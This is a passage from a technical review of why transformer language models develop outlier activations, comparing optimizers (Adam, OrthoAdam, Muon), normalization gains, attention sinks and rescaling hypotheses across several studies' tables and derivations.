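One further run used no position encoding. Its kurtosis was 283.3, compared with 263.7 in the otherwise identical model in the first row. Luo and colleagues had proposed position embeddings as the source of BERT's outliers. The perplexity of the model without position encoding was 27.4, so it had learned nearly as much as the first-row model, unlike the RoBERTa that Luo and colleagues trained without position embeddings.

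### First token and later tokens

Judging by the ordinary-softmax row, at 323.0, OrthoAdam seems to fail without softmax-1. Kaul and colleagues' results from longer runs are more precise because they separate out the first token. All the models in the next table have a single-scale norm and no biases. The GPT-2 and Llama 2 models each have about 130 million parameters and trained on about 42 billion tokens.

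| Model | Optimizer | Attention | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Adam | softmax | 22.9 | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| GPT-2 | Adam | softmax-1 | 22.7 | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | softmax | 23.1 | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 22.8 | 10.1 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 | Adam | softmax | 17.4 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Llama 2 | Adam | softmax-1 | 17.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
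| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | softmax | 17.4 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam | softmax-1 | 17.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, softmax-1 alone lowered kurtosis at the first token by two thirds and had no effect on later tokens. OrthoAdam alone lowered it by 86% at later tokens but only 13% at the first. A 60-million-parameter GPT-2 showed the same pattern. This fits the distinction between massive activations, which are tied to attention sinks, and persistent outlier dimensions, which are not. It also agrees with Qiu and colleagues' finding that changing the attention function eliminated the massive activations but not the persistent outliers.

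The first table probably gives kurtosis at the first token, although Kaul and colleagues don't specify this. Their texts were 256 tokens long. In the longer GPT-2 run with OrthoAdam and softmax, the average over all positions would be about 22, so the table's value of 323.0 for the same design must come mainly from the first token. The choice of position matters less for models with softmax-1, because their longer runs have similar values at all positions. The high kurtosis that returned with per-channel gains therefore probably affects later tokens too, but separate figures for the first and later tokens would help check this.

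Under OrthoAdam, later tokens still had an average kurtosis of 20.2 with softmax, compared with 7.3 with softmax-1. A few of these tokens could account for the difference, since full stops and line breaks can also carry massive activations. If one later token in 60 had nearly the maximum kurtosis for 768 channels, about 766, the average would rise by roughly the observed 13.

The first token's remaining kurtosis of 446.4 is harder to explain. A single-scale norm and random optimizer axes should give a value near 3 by the symmetry argument, however large the first token's values are, so something in these runs must still have favoured the stored channels. It could be a restricted form of $Q$ that leaves some of the original axes intact, or rounding, if the runs used 16-bit numbers. The largest activation at the first token averaged 4,285 across layers, and at that size neighbouring 16-bit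 values are at least 4 apart. Softmax can explain why the model needs a large component at the first token, but not why that component lies along a single channel.

### Larger models, and whether the component shrinks

Kaul and colleagues also compared the standard setup with a combination of OrthoAdam, softmax-1 and a single-scale norm in GPT-2 models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The combination lowered kurtosis to between 3.0 and 3.1 at all positions. Without OrthoAdam and softmax-1, kurtosis at later tokens rose from 77.9 in the 60-million-parameter model to 351.9 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

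Most of that increase comes from the width of the models, which grew from 512 to 2,048 channels. Kaul and colleagues show that when one channel dominates a vector, the vector's kurtosis roughly equals the number of channels. Kurtosis at later tokens was between 15% and 18% of the width at all four sizes. But at the first token it rose from 61% to 81% of the width, so the largest values there became more concentrated as the models grew.

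The largest activations also show that the component shrank, rather than only turning away from the axes. In the 1.4-billion model, the largest value at the first token fell from 56,798 to 182, averaged over layers. A vector with 2,048 entries, none larger than 182, has a length of at most $182\sqrt{2048} \approx 8{,}200$. The original vector was at least 56,798 long, so it shrank by a factor of about 7 or more. Softmax-1 is the likely reason, since with it attention heads no longer need a token to serve as a sink.

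At later tokens, the largest value fell from 7,051 to 132. By the same calculation, the vectors became at least 15% shorter, but a rotation away from the axes could explain the rest of the drop. This fits He and colleagues' finding that the optimizer mainly affects alignment.

### The Llama 2 result

The Llama 2 results don't follow the GPT-2 pattern. Kurtosis at later tokens was 169.5 with OrthoAdam and no softmax-1, compared with 170.0 with Adam. The two models also had the same perplexity, and their largest activations and shares of first-token attention differed by less than 2%.

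The agreement is suspiciously close, because two separately trained models usually differ more even when they use the same optimizer. A mislabelled run or a setting that failed to switch on OrthoAdam would explain the numbers, but Kaul and colleagues don't comment on them.

If the numbers are right, they contradict the paper's claims that adaptive optimizers are the primary cause of the outliers and that attention sinks are unrelated to them. In Llama 2, changing only the optimizer had no effect, and changing only the attention function had no effect at later tokens, but making both changes lowered kurtosis at those tokens to 6.9. That would mean the two changes interact. If the numbers are wrong, the only evidence for the separate effects of OrthoAdam and softmax-1 comes from GPT-2 models with at most 130 million parameters, because Kaul and colleagues made both changes at once in the larger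 ones.

### Why gains can restore alignment

An optimizer that treats all rotations of a weight matrix alike can still train an axis-dependent model, because the gains are parameters tied to the axes. A single gradient step on the gains shows this.

Suppose a layer multiplies the normalized vector by $A = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W$, and let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $A$. All gains start at 1. The gradient for gain $i$ is then

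$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma_i} = \sum_k G_{ik}W_{ik} = \big(GW^\top\big)_{ii}.$$

So the gradient for the gains depends only on the diagonal of $M = GW^\top$. Let $D$ be $M$ with its off-diagonal entries set to zero. A gradient descent step on the gains changes $A$ by $-\eta\,DW$.

Rotating the stream by an orthogonal matrix $R$ turns the weights into $R^\top W$, the gradient into $R^\top G$, and $M$ into $R^\top M R$. The two models remain rotated copies of each other after the step only if the diagonal part of $R^\top M R$ equals $R^\top D R$. This usually fails because $R^\top D R$ usually isn't diagonal, so the models stop being rotated copies of each other, whatever optimizer trains $W$. A single multiplier for all channels avoids this. Its gradient is $\mathrm{tr}(M)$, and since $\mathrm{tr}(R^\top M R) = \mathrm{tr}(M)$, both models change it by the same amount.

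The calculation shows that gains make the axes special during training, but it does not show that they make a few channels very large. One possible cause of this growth is feedback between a gain and the values in its channel. Adam should weaken this feedback by evening out the step sizes of different gains, which OrthoAdam does not do. If only one of 768 gains has a non-zero gradient, Adam's first step moves that gain by $\eta$. OrthoAdam spreads the gradient over 768 rotated entries, moves each entry by $\eta$ and rotates back. This moves the gain with the gradient by about $\sqrt{2\cdot 768/\pi}\;\eta \approx 22\,\eta$ and each of the other gains by about $0.6\,\eta$.

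This might explain why kurtosis in the models with per-channel RMSNorm was higher under OrthoAdam than under Adam. But with LayerNorm, kurtosis was lower under OrthoAdam (188.4) than under Adam (244.7), so the explanation remains a conjecture.

### How Muon works

Adam evens out the step sizes of individual weights, while Muon evens out the step sizes of the directions in a weight matrix. It keeps a running average $M_t$ of the gradient matrices, as SGD with momentum does. It then splits this average into its singular value decomposition, sets all the singular values to 1 and moves the weights along the result:

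$$M_t = U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,UV^\top.$$

The orthonormal columns of $U$ and $V$ are the output and input directions of the update, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains their strengths. Leaving out $\Sigma$ gives weak directions in the gradient the same weight as strong ones.

Computing this decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^\top$ with a few matrix multiplications, a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration. In its simplest form, the procedure scales $M_t$ down to get a starting matrix $X$ and then repeats

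$$X \leftarrow \tfrac32 X - \tfrac12 XX^\top X.$$

This leaves the directions unchanged and changes each singular value $s$ to $\tfrac32 s - \tfrac12 s^3$. Repeating it takes a value of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999.

Muon is rotation-equivariant. Rotating the gradient to $R_1 M_t R_2$, with orthogonal $R_1$ and $R_2$, changes its decomposition to $(R_1U)\,\Sigma\,(V^\top R_2)$ and the update to $R_1\,UV^\top R_2$, which is the original update with the same rotations applied.

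But this holds only for the matrices that Muon trains. Gains and biases are vectors, and orthogonalizing a vector's update would only rescale it to a fixed length. Researchers usually train them with Adam, along with the embeddings and often the unembedding matrix. In *AdamW or Muon?*, for example, the blogger lucaslingle used AdamW for the embeddings, the unembedding and the RMSNorm gains in a Muon run. A model described as trained with Muon can therefore still have at least two sources of axis preference. The gains act along the channels, and Adam separately scales the update to each entry of the embeddings, which feed into the residual stream.

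### Removing every source at once

Park and colleagues aimed to remove all of these sources in a model large enough for practical use. They chose Muon over Shampoo and SOAP partly for its speed. In their tests, Muon processed tokens at 98% of Adam's rate, while Shampoo reached 76%.

The experiments replaced the usual RMSNorm with a version that has a single learned scale. Without a learned multiplier, dividing the unit-length vectors by $\sqrt d$ made activations so small that early training was slow, and fixing the scale at 1 made training unstable later. Learning the scale avoided both problems.

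Their third change was to add a learned square matrix after the embeddings and another before the unembedding. They still trained the embeddings with Adam, because orthogonalizing such large matrices slowed training by another 6%, and the added matrices are meant to keep Adam from favouring particular axes of the residual stream. Each added matrix starts out orthogonal and can be multiplied into the neighbouring embedding matrix after training, so the finished model has the standard design.

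The table shows the results for LLaMA-style models with 1.4 billion parameters after 100 billion tokens.

| Weight matrices | Embeddings | Norm | Embedding projection | Perplexity | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | per-channel gains | no | 11.4 | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | per-channel gains | no | 11.4 | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | per-channel gains | no | 11.7 | 361.35 |
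| Muon | Adam | per-channel gains | yes | 12.3 | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | single scale | no | 11.2 | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | single scale | yes | 11.2 | 0.04 |

Replacing Adam with Muon for the weight matrices lowered excess kurtosis by only 13%. Adam may still be an important cause, because the experiment kept the normalization gains and the Adam-trained embeddings, and either could be enough to produce outliers on its own.

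In the third row, Muon trained the embeddings too, which left the gains as the main source of axis preference, and excess kurtosis was still 361.35. This supports Kaul and colleagues' result for OrthoAdam with per-channel gains. In the fifth row, the gains were removed and Adam trained only the embeddings. Kurtosis was much lower but still far from the Gaussian value, so Adam's preference for the stored axes can enter the residual stream through the embeddings alone. With all three changes, excess kurtosis was 0.04, almost exactly the value the symmetry argument predicts, and it stayed near zero throughout training.

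The ablation has no Adam run with the single-scale norm or the projection, so it can't show how much either would help under Adam. The Adam baseline may also have unusually large outliers because Park and colleagues trained it with a peak learning rate of 0.005, five times the rate at which He and colleagues saw large outliers in their smaller models.

The kurtosis values are hard to compare with those of other studies. These models have about 2,000 channels, so an average per-token excess kurtosis of 1,819 would require almost every token's vector to have nearly all its magnitude in a single channel. Park and colleagues more likely pooled the values of many tokens, in which case a few massive activations could dominate the result.

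The full recipe also kept kurtosis low in a longer run, in which Park and colleagues trained the 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. The kurtosis of an Adam model trained under the same conditions did not stay low. At full precision, the new model averaged 44.4 over ten tests and the Adam model averaged 45.9. After 100 billion tokens, their averages had been almost equal, at 41.4 and 41.5. Avoiding outliers may slightly reduce performance in long runs, but one pair of models is not enough to establish this. Park and colleagues did not try other model sizes.

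### Sinks without aligned outliers

Park and colleagues kept the ordinary softmax, and their model still had attention sinks. In the Adam model, the queries and keys of the heads with sinks had very large values in a few channels, whereas in the new model the same heads spread these magnitudes over many channels. Attention sinks can therefore work without a few dominant channels, and they can coexist with low kurtosis without softmax-1.

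This makes the first-token result for OrthoAdam look even more like a leftover preference for the stored axes. With ordinary softmax, Kaul and colleagues' models had a kurtosis in the hundreds, while Park and colleagues' had an excess kurtosis near zero. So the attention function can't be aligning the large values with those axes, although it may well affect their size.

Park and colleagues report that their model has no massive activations. But they looked for individual activations more than six standard deviations from the mean, and this test would not detect a large component that isn't aligned with any axis. Comparing the length of the first token's vector with the lengths of other tokens' vectors would show whether the component is really gone.

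### Conflicting measurements of Muon

In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models of 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with up to six optimizers. At 760 million parameters, they measured the max-median ratio of the vectors entering the last linear layer, which converts the stream into vocabulary scores. Muon consistently had the lowest ratio. This result is more favourable to Muon on its own than Park and colleagues' ablation, in which the model that used Muon without the other two changes had outliers nearly as extreme as the Adam model's.

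The two studies may have measured different kinds of outlier. Massive activations usually disappear in the last few layers, so a measurement at the end of the network captures mainly the persistent outlier dimensions. Park and colleagues' kurtosis may reflect mainly the massive activations. If so, Muon could reduce the persistent outlier dimensions but leave the massive activations. A study could test this by measuring both in the same models, layer by layer and with the first token separate.

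Vlassis and colleagues also found the highest ratios with Shampoo, whereas He and colleagues had found that Shampoo greatly reduces outliers. The gains could explain this disagreement. He and colleagues' comparison used a normalization without gains, while Vlassis and colleagues used the OLMo 2 design, which normalizes the output of each attention and feed-forward layer and applies per-channel gains just before adding it to the stream. A large gain there directly increases what the layer adds to the corresponding channel, whichever optimizer trains the matrices.

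The ratio rose with the learning rate under every optimizer Vlassis and colleagues tried, including Muon. If nothing made the stored axes special, a higher learning rate could make the vectors longer, but the ratio would stay near the Gaussian-noise value of about 5. The increase suggests that something in all of these models still favored certain axes, and the gains are the most obvious candidate. Repeating the runs with a single-scale norm and an embedding projection would show whether the ratio still rises with the learning rate.

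## The case that models use the outliers to rescale their activations

Per-channel gains and Adam's per-parameter scaling help explain why large values line up with single channels, but they explain less about why the residual stream carries such a large component at all. He et al. found that token vectors shared a large component under all four optimizers they compared, even when it wasn't aligned with a single channel. Qiu et al. propose that the component is large because of what they call outlier-driven rescaling, in which a large channel raises the root-mean-square value by which RMSNorm divides and so shrinks every other channel.

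### How one channel shrinks the others

If a vector has 1,023 channels of size 1 and one of size 32, its mean square is $(1{,}023+32^2)/1{,}024 \approx 2$, so its root-mean-square value is about 1.41. Dividing by this reduces the ordinary channels from 1 to 0.71 and the outlier from 32 to 22.6. A gain of 0.006 on the outlier's channel then reduces it to 0.14. The next layer receives the ordinary channels at 71% of the size they would have had without the outlier, and almost nothing from the outlier itself.

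The small gain is part of the mechanism. RMSNorm without gains gives every vector the length $\sqrt d$, here 32, so a larger outlier only takes length away from the other channels. Suppressing the outlier afterwards shortens the whole output, in this case to 22.6. Qiu and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the outlier's size divided by the length of the vector, and let the outlier's gain be at most $\delta$ times the largest gain $\gamma_{\max}$. Then

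$$\text{RMS}(\text{output}) \;\le\; \gamma_{\max}\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\delta^2r^2}.$$

If $\delta$ is below 1, this limit falls as the outlier grows. The inequality shows that a network can control its scale this way, but not that trained networks do.

A fixed reduction would add nothing, because the network could get the same result by setting all its gains to 0.71. Rescaling is useful only if it differs between tokens. It could differ because the outlier varies, but even a constant outlier would rescale tokens differently if their ordinary channels differ in size. Suppose a second token has ordinary channels of size 2 instead of 1. Without an outlier, RMSNorm returns 1 for both tokens. With an outlier of 32 in each, the ordinary channels come out at 0.71 and 0.89. With an outlier of 320, they come out at 0.10 and 0.20, which nearly preserves the original two-to-one ratio. A large constant channel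 could therefore let a network preserve differences in vector length that normalization would otherwise remove. This follows from the formula, but no experiment has shown that networks use the effect. Qiu and colleagues list why networks need rescaling at all as an open question.

The rescaling may also help training, because a larger denominator shrinks the gradients that flow from a layer back into the stream, by roughly the same factor of 0.71 in the example. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* mentions earlier work that treats massive activations as regulators of gradient flow.

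Qiu and colleagues see the same mechanism in attention sinks. Softmax divides by a sum over tokens, so one token with a very high score reduces the weight of all the others. If a sink takes 80% of a head's attention and its value vector is close to zero, the head's output shrinks to about a fifth of what the other tokens alone would have produced. Sinks tend to have small value vectors, just as the outlier channel in the example has a small gain. Outside language models, researchers had already traced outliers in the internal feature maps of the image generator StyleGAN to normalization, where the outliers served to scale the signal.

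### Small gains on the outlier channel

The clearest sign that layers suppress the outlier comes from a model with 24.6 billion parameters, of which each token uses only a small part. Channel 304 of its residual stream had large activations at every token. Most of the model's normalization gains stayed close to 1, but in channel 304 they were far from 1 in every layer and fell as low as 0.004.

In BERT, by contrast, the gains on the outlier channels are unusually large. The position of the normalization may explain the difference. In a post-norm model, a tiny gain would remove the outlier from the residual stream, and the next normalization would no longer divide by a large number. A pre-norm gain affects only the copy that one layer reads, so the outlier stays in the stream for later layers.

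The pattern probably doesn't hold for all pre-norm models either. Dettmers and colleagues measured outliers after the gains were applied and counted values of 6 or more. In a stream of 4,096 channels, no value can exceed 64 after the division, and a gain of 0.004 would reduce even that to 0.26, far below 6. The layers in those older models evidently receive large values from their outlier channels.

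Small gains are also weak evidence that the model uses the outliers to rescale its activations. Even if Adam made a channel large for no useful reason, training would probably shrink its gain, because ignoring the channel would lower the loss. Testing the hypothesis requires retraining the model with the outliers or the normalization changed.

### Taking the outliers away

Qiu and colleagues did this with models of 2 billion parameters, 28 layers and 2,048 channels, each trained on 120 billion tokens. The design closely follows Llama 3 and Qwen3, with pre-norm RMSNorm and SwiGLU feed-forward layers. The gated models in the table have a learned gate on the attention output, as Qwen3-Next does, which leaves mainly the persistent outlier dimensions.

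| Attention | Other change | Peak learning rate | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.0043 | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Ordinary | Stream clipped at 10 or at 100 | 0.0043 | diverged | diverged |
| Ordinary | Stream clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Ordinary | Sigmoid in the feed-forward layers | 0.0043 | 1,300 | 1.975 |
| Ordinary | Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 0.0005 | 73 | 2.216 |
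| Gated | None | 0.0043 | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated | Stream clipped at 10 | 0.0043 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated | Stream clipped at 1,000 | 0.0043 | 1,000 | 1.958 |
| Gated | Sigmoid in the feed-forward layers | 0.0043 | 800 | 1.955 |
| Gated | Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 0.002 | 32 | 2.041 |
| Gated | Dynamic Tanh followed by a gate | 0.002 | 53 | 1.969 |
| Gated | PreAffine | 0.0043 | 640 | 1.954 |
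| Gated | GatedNorm | 0.0043 | 430 | 1.951 |

Clipping replaces every value above a threshold with the threshold. With ordinary attention, training failed at thresholds of 10 and 100, and at 1,000 the loss curve had frequent spikes. With gated attention, training succeeded even at a threshold of 10, with a final loss only 0.003 higher, or about 0.3% in perplexity. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the instability comes mainly from attention, and that persistent outliers also contribute to performance. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because the table reports only one run per setting and a difference of 0.003 could be noise.

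Clipping may not prevent the rescaling. RMSNorm's output depends only on the ratios between channels, so the network can keep a capped channel dominant by making the others smaller. If the ordinary channels shrink to 0.1, one channel at the cap of 10 still reduces their normalized values by 59% in a stream of 2,048 channels. We therefore can't infer how much the rescaling helps from how little harm clipping does.

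Dynamic Tanh removes the interaction between channels altogether. It replaces normalization with

$$\text{DyT}(x)_i = \gamma_i\tanh(\alpha x_i)+\beta_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is learned, and each output depends on a single channel. With ordinary attention, the largest activation fell to 73, but training was stable only at the lowest of the four learning rates tried. Qiu and colleagues give the increase in loss as 0.259, although the two losses in their table differ by 0.252. Either figure is large, corresponding to almost 30% higher perplexity. But the learning rate was about a ninth of the baseline's, and they report no ordinary model at that rate, so some of the loss may come from slower learning.

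Sun, Canziani and colleagues also replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, a bounded function, in their 7-billion-parameter models, but perplexity did not rise. They used a learning rate of 0.0003 both with and without Dynamic Tanh, a fourteenth of the baseline rate in the 2-billion-parameter runs. One possible explanation for the different results is that normalization, with or without outliers, mainly helps keep training stable at high learning rates. The models also differ in size and data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

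In the sigmoid rows, the feed-forward layers use a sigmoid, which stays between 0 and 1 and so limits what they can write to the stream. With ordinary attention, replacing SwiGLU with the sigmoid version raised the loss by 0.011, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to missing rescaling. But with gated attention, the sigmoid version was slightly better than SwiGLU, even with the normalization layers unchanged. So if the sigmoid version was missing some rescaling, it was probably the kind that happens in attention, not the kind attributed to persistent outlier dimensions.

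### Supplying the rescaling by other means

A more persuasive test is to offer the network a substitute and see whether the outliers disappear. PreAffine puts a second learned multiplier, $a$, in front of the normalization:

$$\text{PreAffine}(x) = \text{RMSNorm}(a\odot x).$$

Unlike the usual gain, $a_i$ affects the denominator. With $a_i = 7.19$, a value of only 4.45 in the residual stream becomes 32 inside the normalization. The network can therefore keep the rescaling without storing a huge value between layers. In the gated 2-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss fell by 0.003. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the largest activation fell from 1,960 to 988, and no single channel still stood out at every token.

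The learned parameters fit this explanation. In one channel of the larger model, $a_i$ reached 7.19 while the ordinary gain was 0.06, so the network enlarged the channel before the division and suppressed it afterwards. The outliers in the PreAffine model also grew sharply during the first tenth of training and then shrank. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the network relied on large activations until the new multipliers were large enough to replace them.

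GatedNorm supplies the rescaling explicitly, with a gate after each normalization. With $y = \text{RMSNorm}(x)$ written as a row, it computes

$$g = \sigma\big(\text{SiLU}(y\,W_1)\,W_2\big),\qquad y' = g\odot y.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and a hidden layer of only 16 numbers connects the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$. In the 2-billion-parameter model, GatedNorm takes 3.7 million parameters, about 0.2% of the total, and the researchers made the feed-forward layers slightly smaller to compensate. The largest activation fell to 430, and the loss fell by 0.006. In the linear-attention model, which has persistent outliers but no massive activations, GatedNorm lowered the largest activation from 510 to 110 and the loss by 0.004. In the 24.6-billion-parameter model, the early surge disappeared, and the most extreme gain was 0.73 instead of 0.004.

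The lower loss isn't good evidence for rescaling, since a gate for every channel lets the network do more than adjust its overall scale. A variant with a single gate per token gives cleaner evidence, because that gate can only shrink the whole vector, as the outlier supposedly does. This variant reduced the persistent outliers about as much as the full version did, while its loss stayed close to that of the model without gates. So when the network had a direct way to rescale each token, it performed about as well with the outliers largely gone.

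Sun, Canziani and colleagues found something similar for massive activations. A gate on the attention output lowered the largest activation from 3,818 to about 200 when it depended on the token's current vector. With learned gates that were the same for all tokens, the largest activation was still between 1,797 and 1,922. It was 1,755 with gates that depended only on the token's position, and 1,966 with gates that depended only on its embedding. Perplexity hardly changed in any of these runs. The differences between gates are consistent with the argument that a fixed change of scale would be pointless. However, the gates acted on attention, so the result may not extend to persistent outlier dimensions.

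Qiu and colleagues used Adam throughout, but it is unclear how much their changes reduced alignment. The largest activation depends on the overall scale of the stream as well as on how much one channel stands out, and it can occur at a single token. The plots for the 24.6-billion-parameter model show channel 304 shrinking relative to its neighbours, but a kurtosis value for each row of the table would have made the results much easier to compare with those of the optimizer experiments.

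### Training without the usual normalization

He and colleagues also removed normalization, but they tried to replace what it does for training. Their Outlier Protected block computes

$$\hat x = x + \beta_1\,\text{Attention}(x),\qquad x_{\text{new}} = \hat x + \beta_2\,\text{FeedForward}(\alpha\hat x).$$

The multipliers $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ keep each layer's contribution small compared with the stream. They are well below 1, and theory suggests making them proportional to $1/\sqrt{\text{depth}}$. Pre-norm models get a similar effect indirectly, because the stream grows with depth while the normalized inputs to the layers do not. The optional constant $\alpha$ scales the input of the feed-forward nonlinearity to a suitable size.

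The third ingredient prevents entropy collapse, a failure in which attention scores grow until softmax puts nearly all of its weight on one token. Normalizing the input to the query and key matrices limits these scores. The Outlier Protected block instead normalizes each head's queries and keys after the matrices produce them, a method called QK-Norm. In models with 320 million parameters, the version with QK-Norm reached a perplexity of 16.2, the same as the ordinary model. Without either normalization, perplexity was 16.6, and training at the same learning rate failed with a less stable implementation of softmax.

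The Outlier Protected block learned as well as pre-norm at every size tested. At 100 million parameters, its perplexity was 18.9, against 19.1 for pre-norm, and at 1.2 billion both designs reached 13.9. In a longer run at 1.2 billion parameters, on 90 billion tokens, the losses stayed close while the new block's kurtosis was at least ten times lower throughout. At 7 billion parameters, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with pre-norm and peaked below 10 with the new block, at matching loss. That run used only 6 billion tokens, less than one per parameter, so it shows that the block works early in training at this size but doesn't show whether it would keep up in a full run.

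These comparisons changed several things at once. A series of models with 130 million parameters separates the effects of those changes. The table gives the peak per-channel kurtosis at the input to the second block, with the standard deviation over three seeds, and a measure of how similar the token vectors are to each other. The changes accumulate over the first six rows.

| Change | Peak kurtosis | Similarity between tokens |
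|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm with RMSNorm) | 131.8 ± 21.2 | 0.72 |
| Layer outputs scaled down | 46.4 ± 14.0 | 0.47 |
| QK-Norm added | 12.7 ± 10.2 | 0.24 |
| Norm before the feed-forward part removed | 11.8 ± 8.0 | 0.29 |
| Norm before the query and key matrices removed | 6.4 ± 1.3 | 0.27 |
| Norm before the value matrix removed (Outlier Protected) | 4.3 ± 1.5 | 0.17 |
| Scaled-down outputs, norm only before the query and key matrices | 64.0 ± 49.5 | 0.37 |

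Kurtosis fell by 90% before He and colleagues removed any normalization layers. The last row also shows that removing most of the normalization isn't enough, since kurtosis stayed high in a model without QK-Norm. At this size, then, much of the improvement comes from smaller layer outputs and better control of attention. However, results vary widely between seeds, and the researchers report kurtosis at a larger size for only one intermediate design, the one with scaled-down layer outputs.

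When He and colleagues put a LayerNorm back between the last Outlier Protected block and the unembedding matrix, kurtosis rose in the few blocks just before it and hardly changed in earlier ones. This result is consistent with the stream developing large channels to control the next normalization, but it also fits other explanations in which normalization favours outliers upstream.

### Similar tokens and high kurtosis

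He and colleagues explain their results through signal propagation, the study of how the similarity between inputs changes as they pass through a network. In the worst case, called rank collapse, all tokens end up with the same vector and later layers can't tell them apart. The connection to outliers comes from the identity that divides token similarity into kurtosis and correlations between channels. If all $n$ token vectors have length $\sqrt d$, dividing that identity by $n^2d$ gives

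$$\text{Kurt}(X) + \frac{1}{n^2d}\sum_{i\neq j}\big(X^\top X\big)_{ij}^2 \;=\; d\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\alpha,\beta}\cos^2\theta_{\alpha\beta},$$

where $\theta_{\alpha\beta}$ is the angle between the vectors of tokens $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

The second term on the left can't be negative, so kurtosis can't exceed $d$ times the mean squared cosine. In a model with 2,048 channels, a kurtosis of 1,000 requires a mean squared cosine of at least 0.49. Consistent with this bound, kurtosis in the 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model peaked above 1,000 in the layer where the average similarity between tokens peaked above 0.8, and the two rose and fell at about the same time. Scaling down the model's layer outputs lowered both. Peak kurtosis fell by a factor of ten, and perplexity rose by 0.2.

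The identity doesn't imply that similar tokens produce high kurtosis. Similar tokens make the right side large, but correlations between channels can account for all of the increase. He et al. calculate an example with independent Gaussian channels in which every pair of tokens has correlation $\rho$. Kurtosis is then about $1+2\rho^2$, which reaches only 3 when all tokens are identical. Similar tokens can explain values in the hundreds only if something else concentrates their shared component in a few channels. Tokens were more similar under SOAP and Shampoo than under Adam, but kurtosis was lower.

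The correlation also doesn't show that similarity between tokens comes first, because a growing outlier raises both measures by itself. For example, two tokens that share an outlier of 32 and have unrelated values of ±1 in 1,023 other channels have a cosine similarity of about 0.5. The parallel curves may therefore describe a single change. Signal propagation predicts well which designs will have outliers under Adam, but it isn't an independent explanation of them.

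### Whether the results conflict

Qiu and colleagues call outlier-driven rescaling essential for transformer training in their paper's title, but He and colleagues trained good models almost without outliers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments changed different things. Clipping limits the outliers but keeps the normalization they act on. Dynamic Tanh removes that normalization, and the models compared differed in little else except the learning rate. The Outlier Protected block also removes it, but makes layer outputs smaller and controls attention separately.

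Both groups also found the main instability in attention. Gating the attention output let the Dynamic Tanh model train at the baseline's learning rate, although it did best at about half that rate. QK-Norm had a similar effect on the models without normalization. Entropy collapse could therefore explain some of the failures that Qiu and colleagues attribute to missing rescaling. A run that combined Dynamic Tanh with the other parts of the Outlier Protected block would help distinguish the two explanations.

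The Outlier Protected block may also remove the need for rescaling. RMSNorm gives the same output if the whole stream doubles, so a layer can't respond to the length of a token's vector unless something like an outlier preserves it. The block has no normalization before the value matrix or the feed-forward part, so with suitable nonlinearities, doubling the stream doubles each layer's output. He et al. think that ordinary models' insensitivity to scale is one cause of outliers. If they are right, the network can control the size of its activations directly in their block, and the block's low kurtosis is compatible with the rescaling hypothesis. But the last model in their ablation was also sensitive to scale and still had an average peak kurtosis of 64, so sensitivity to scale can't fully explain the block's low kurtosis.

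The results of Sun, Canziani and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the claim that the outliers' size serves a purpose. Training without weight decay, which normally pulls weights towards zero, raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, but perplexity worsened from 10.1 to 10.4. Computing the loss only at positions after the first 1,024 tokens raised the largest activation to 38,470 and left perplexity at 10.1. These are massive activations, which occur at a few tokens. The normalized vectors at those tokens are already nearly constant, so further growth would change them little. For persistent outlier dimensions, nobody has shown that their size settles at a value useful for rescaling.

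On balance, the experiments support a narrower claim than the title. Models with ordinary normalization probably use large components to adjust their scale, and they work less well without these components or a substitute. Models with other designs can work without them.

### Why the component might lie on a single channel

Rescaling can explain why activations have a large component, but not why that component is concentrated in a few channels. The denominator of RMSNorm depends only on the length of the vector, and a component of length 32 adds the same amount to the squared length whether it occupies one channel or all of them. Models trained with SOAP, or with Muon and a single-scale norm, could therefore rescale their activations while showing almost no outliers. So neither their low kurtosis nor the rotation experiments of Elhage and colleagues are evidence against the hypothesis.

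The per-channel gain applied after the division could favour putting the large component in a single channel. The network has to suppress this component to keep it from dominating the layer, and the gain can do this only if the component lies along a coordinate axis. If it points in some other direction $u$, the gain can't remove it without also distorting or removing other information, so the network would have to make the next weight matrices ignore $u$ instead.

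Those matrices can learn to suppress an unaligned component, so alignment is never necessary, but using the gain may be easier. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the query, key and value matrices together have 3,072 weights for each channel of the stream, and the two input matrices of a SwiGLU layer have 12,288. A single gain scales all the weights that read a channel in one layer. If this makes an aligned component easier to suppress, training might favour networks that happen to have one.

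This is an inference from the mechanism, and none of these studies tests it. It fits the finding that models with per-channel gains had aligned outliers under both OrthoAdam and Muon, whereas suitable models with a single-scale norm did not. It can't explain alignment in general, because models without any per-channel gain also develop outliers under Adam. A simple first check would be whether the outlier channels in the models of Kaul and colleagues and of Park and colleagues have gains far below 1, as they should if the argument is right. A stronger test would be to retrain such a model with a minimum of, say, 0.5 on every gain and measure whether the large component moves away from the axes.

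## What the outliers do to quantization

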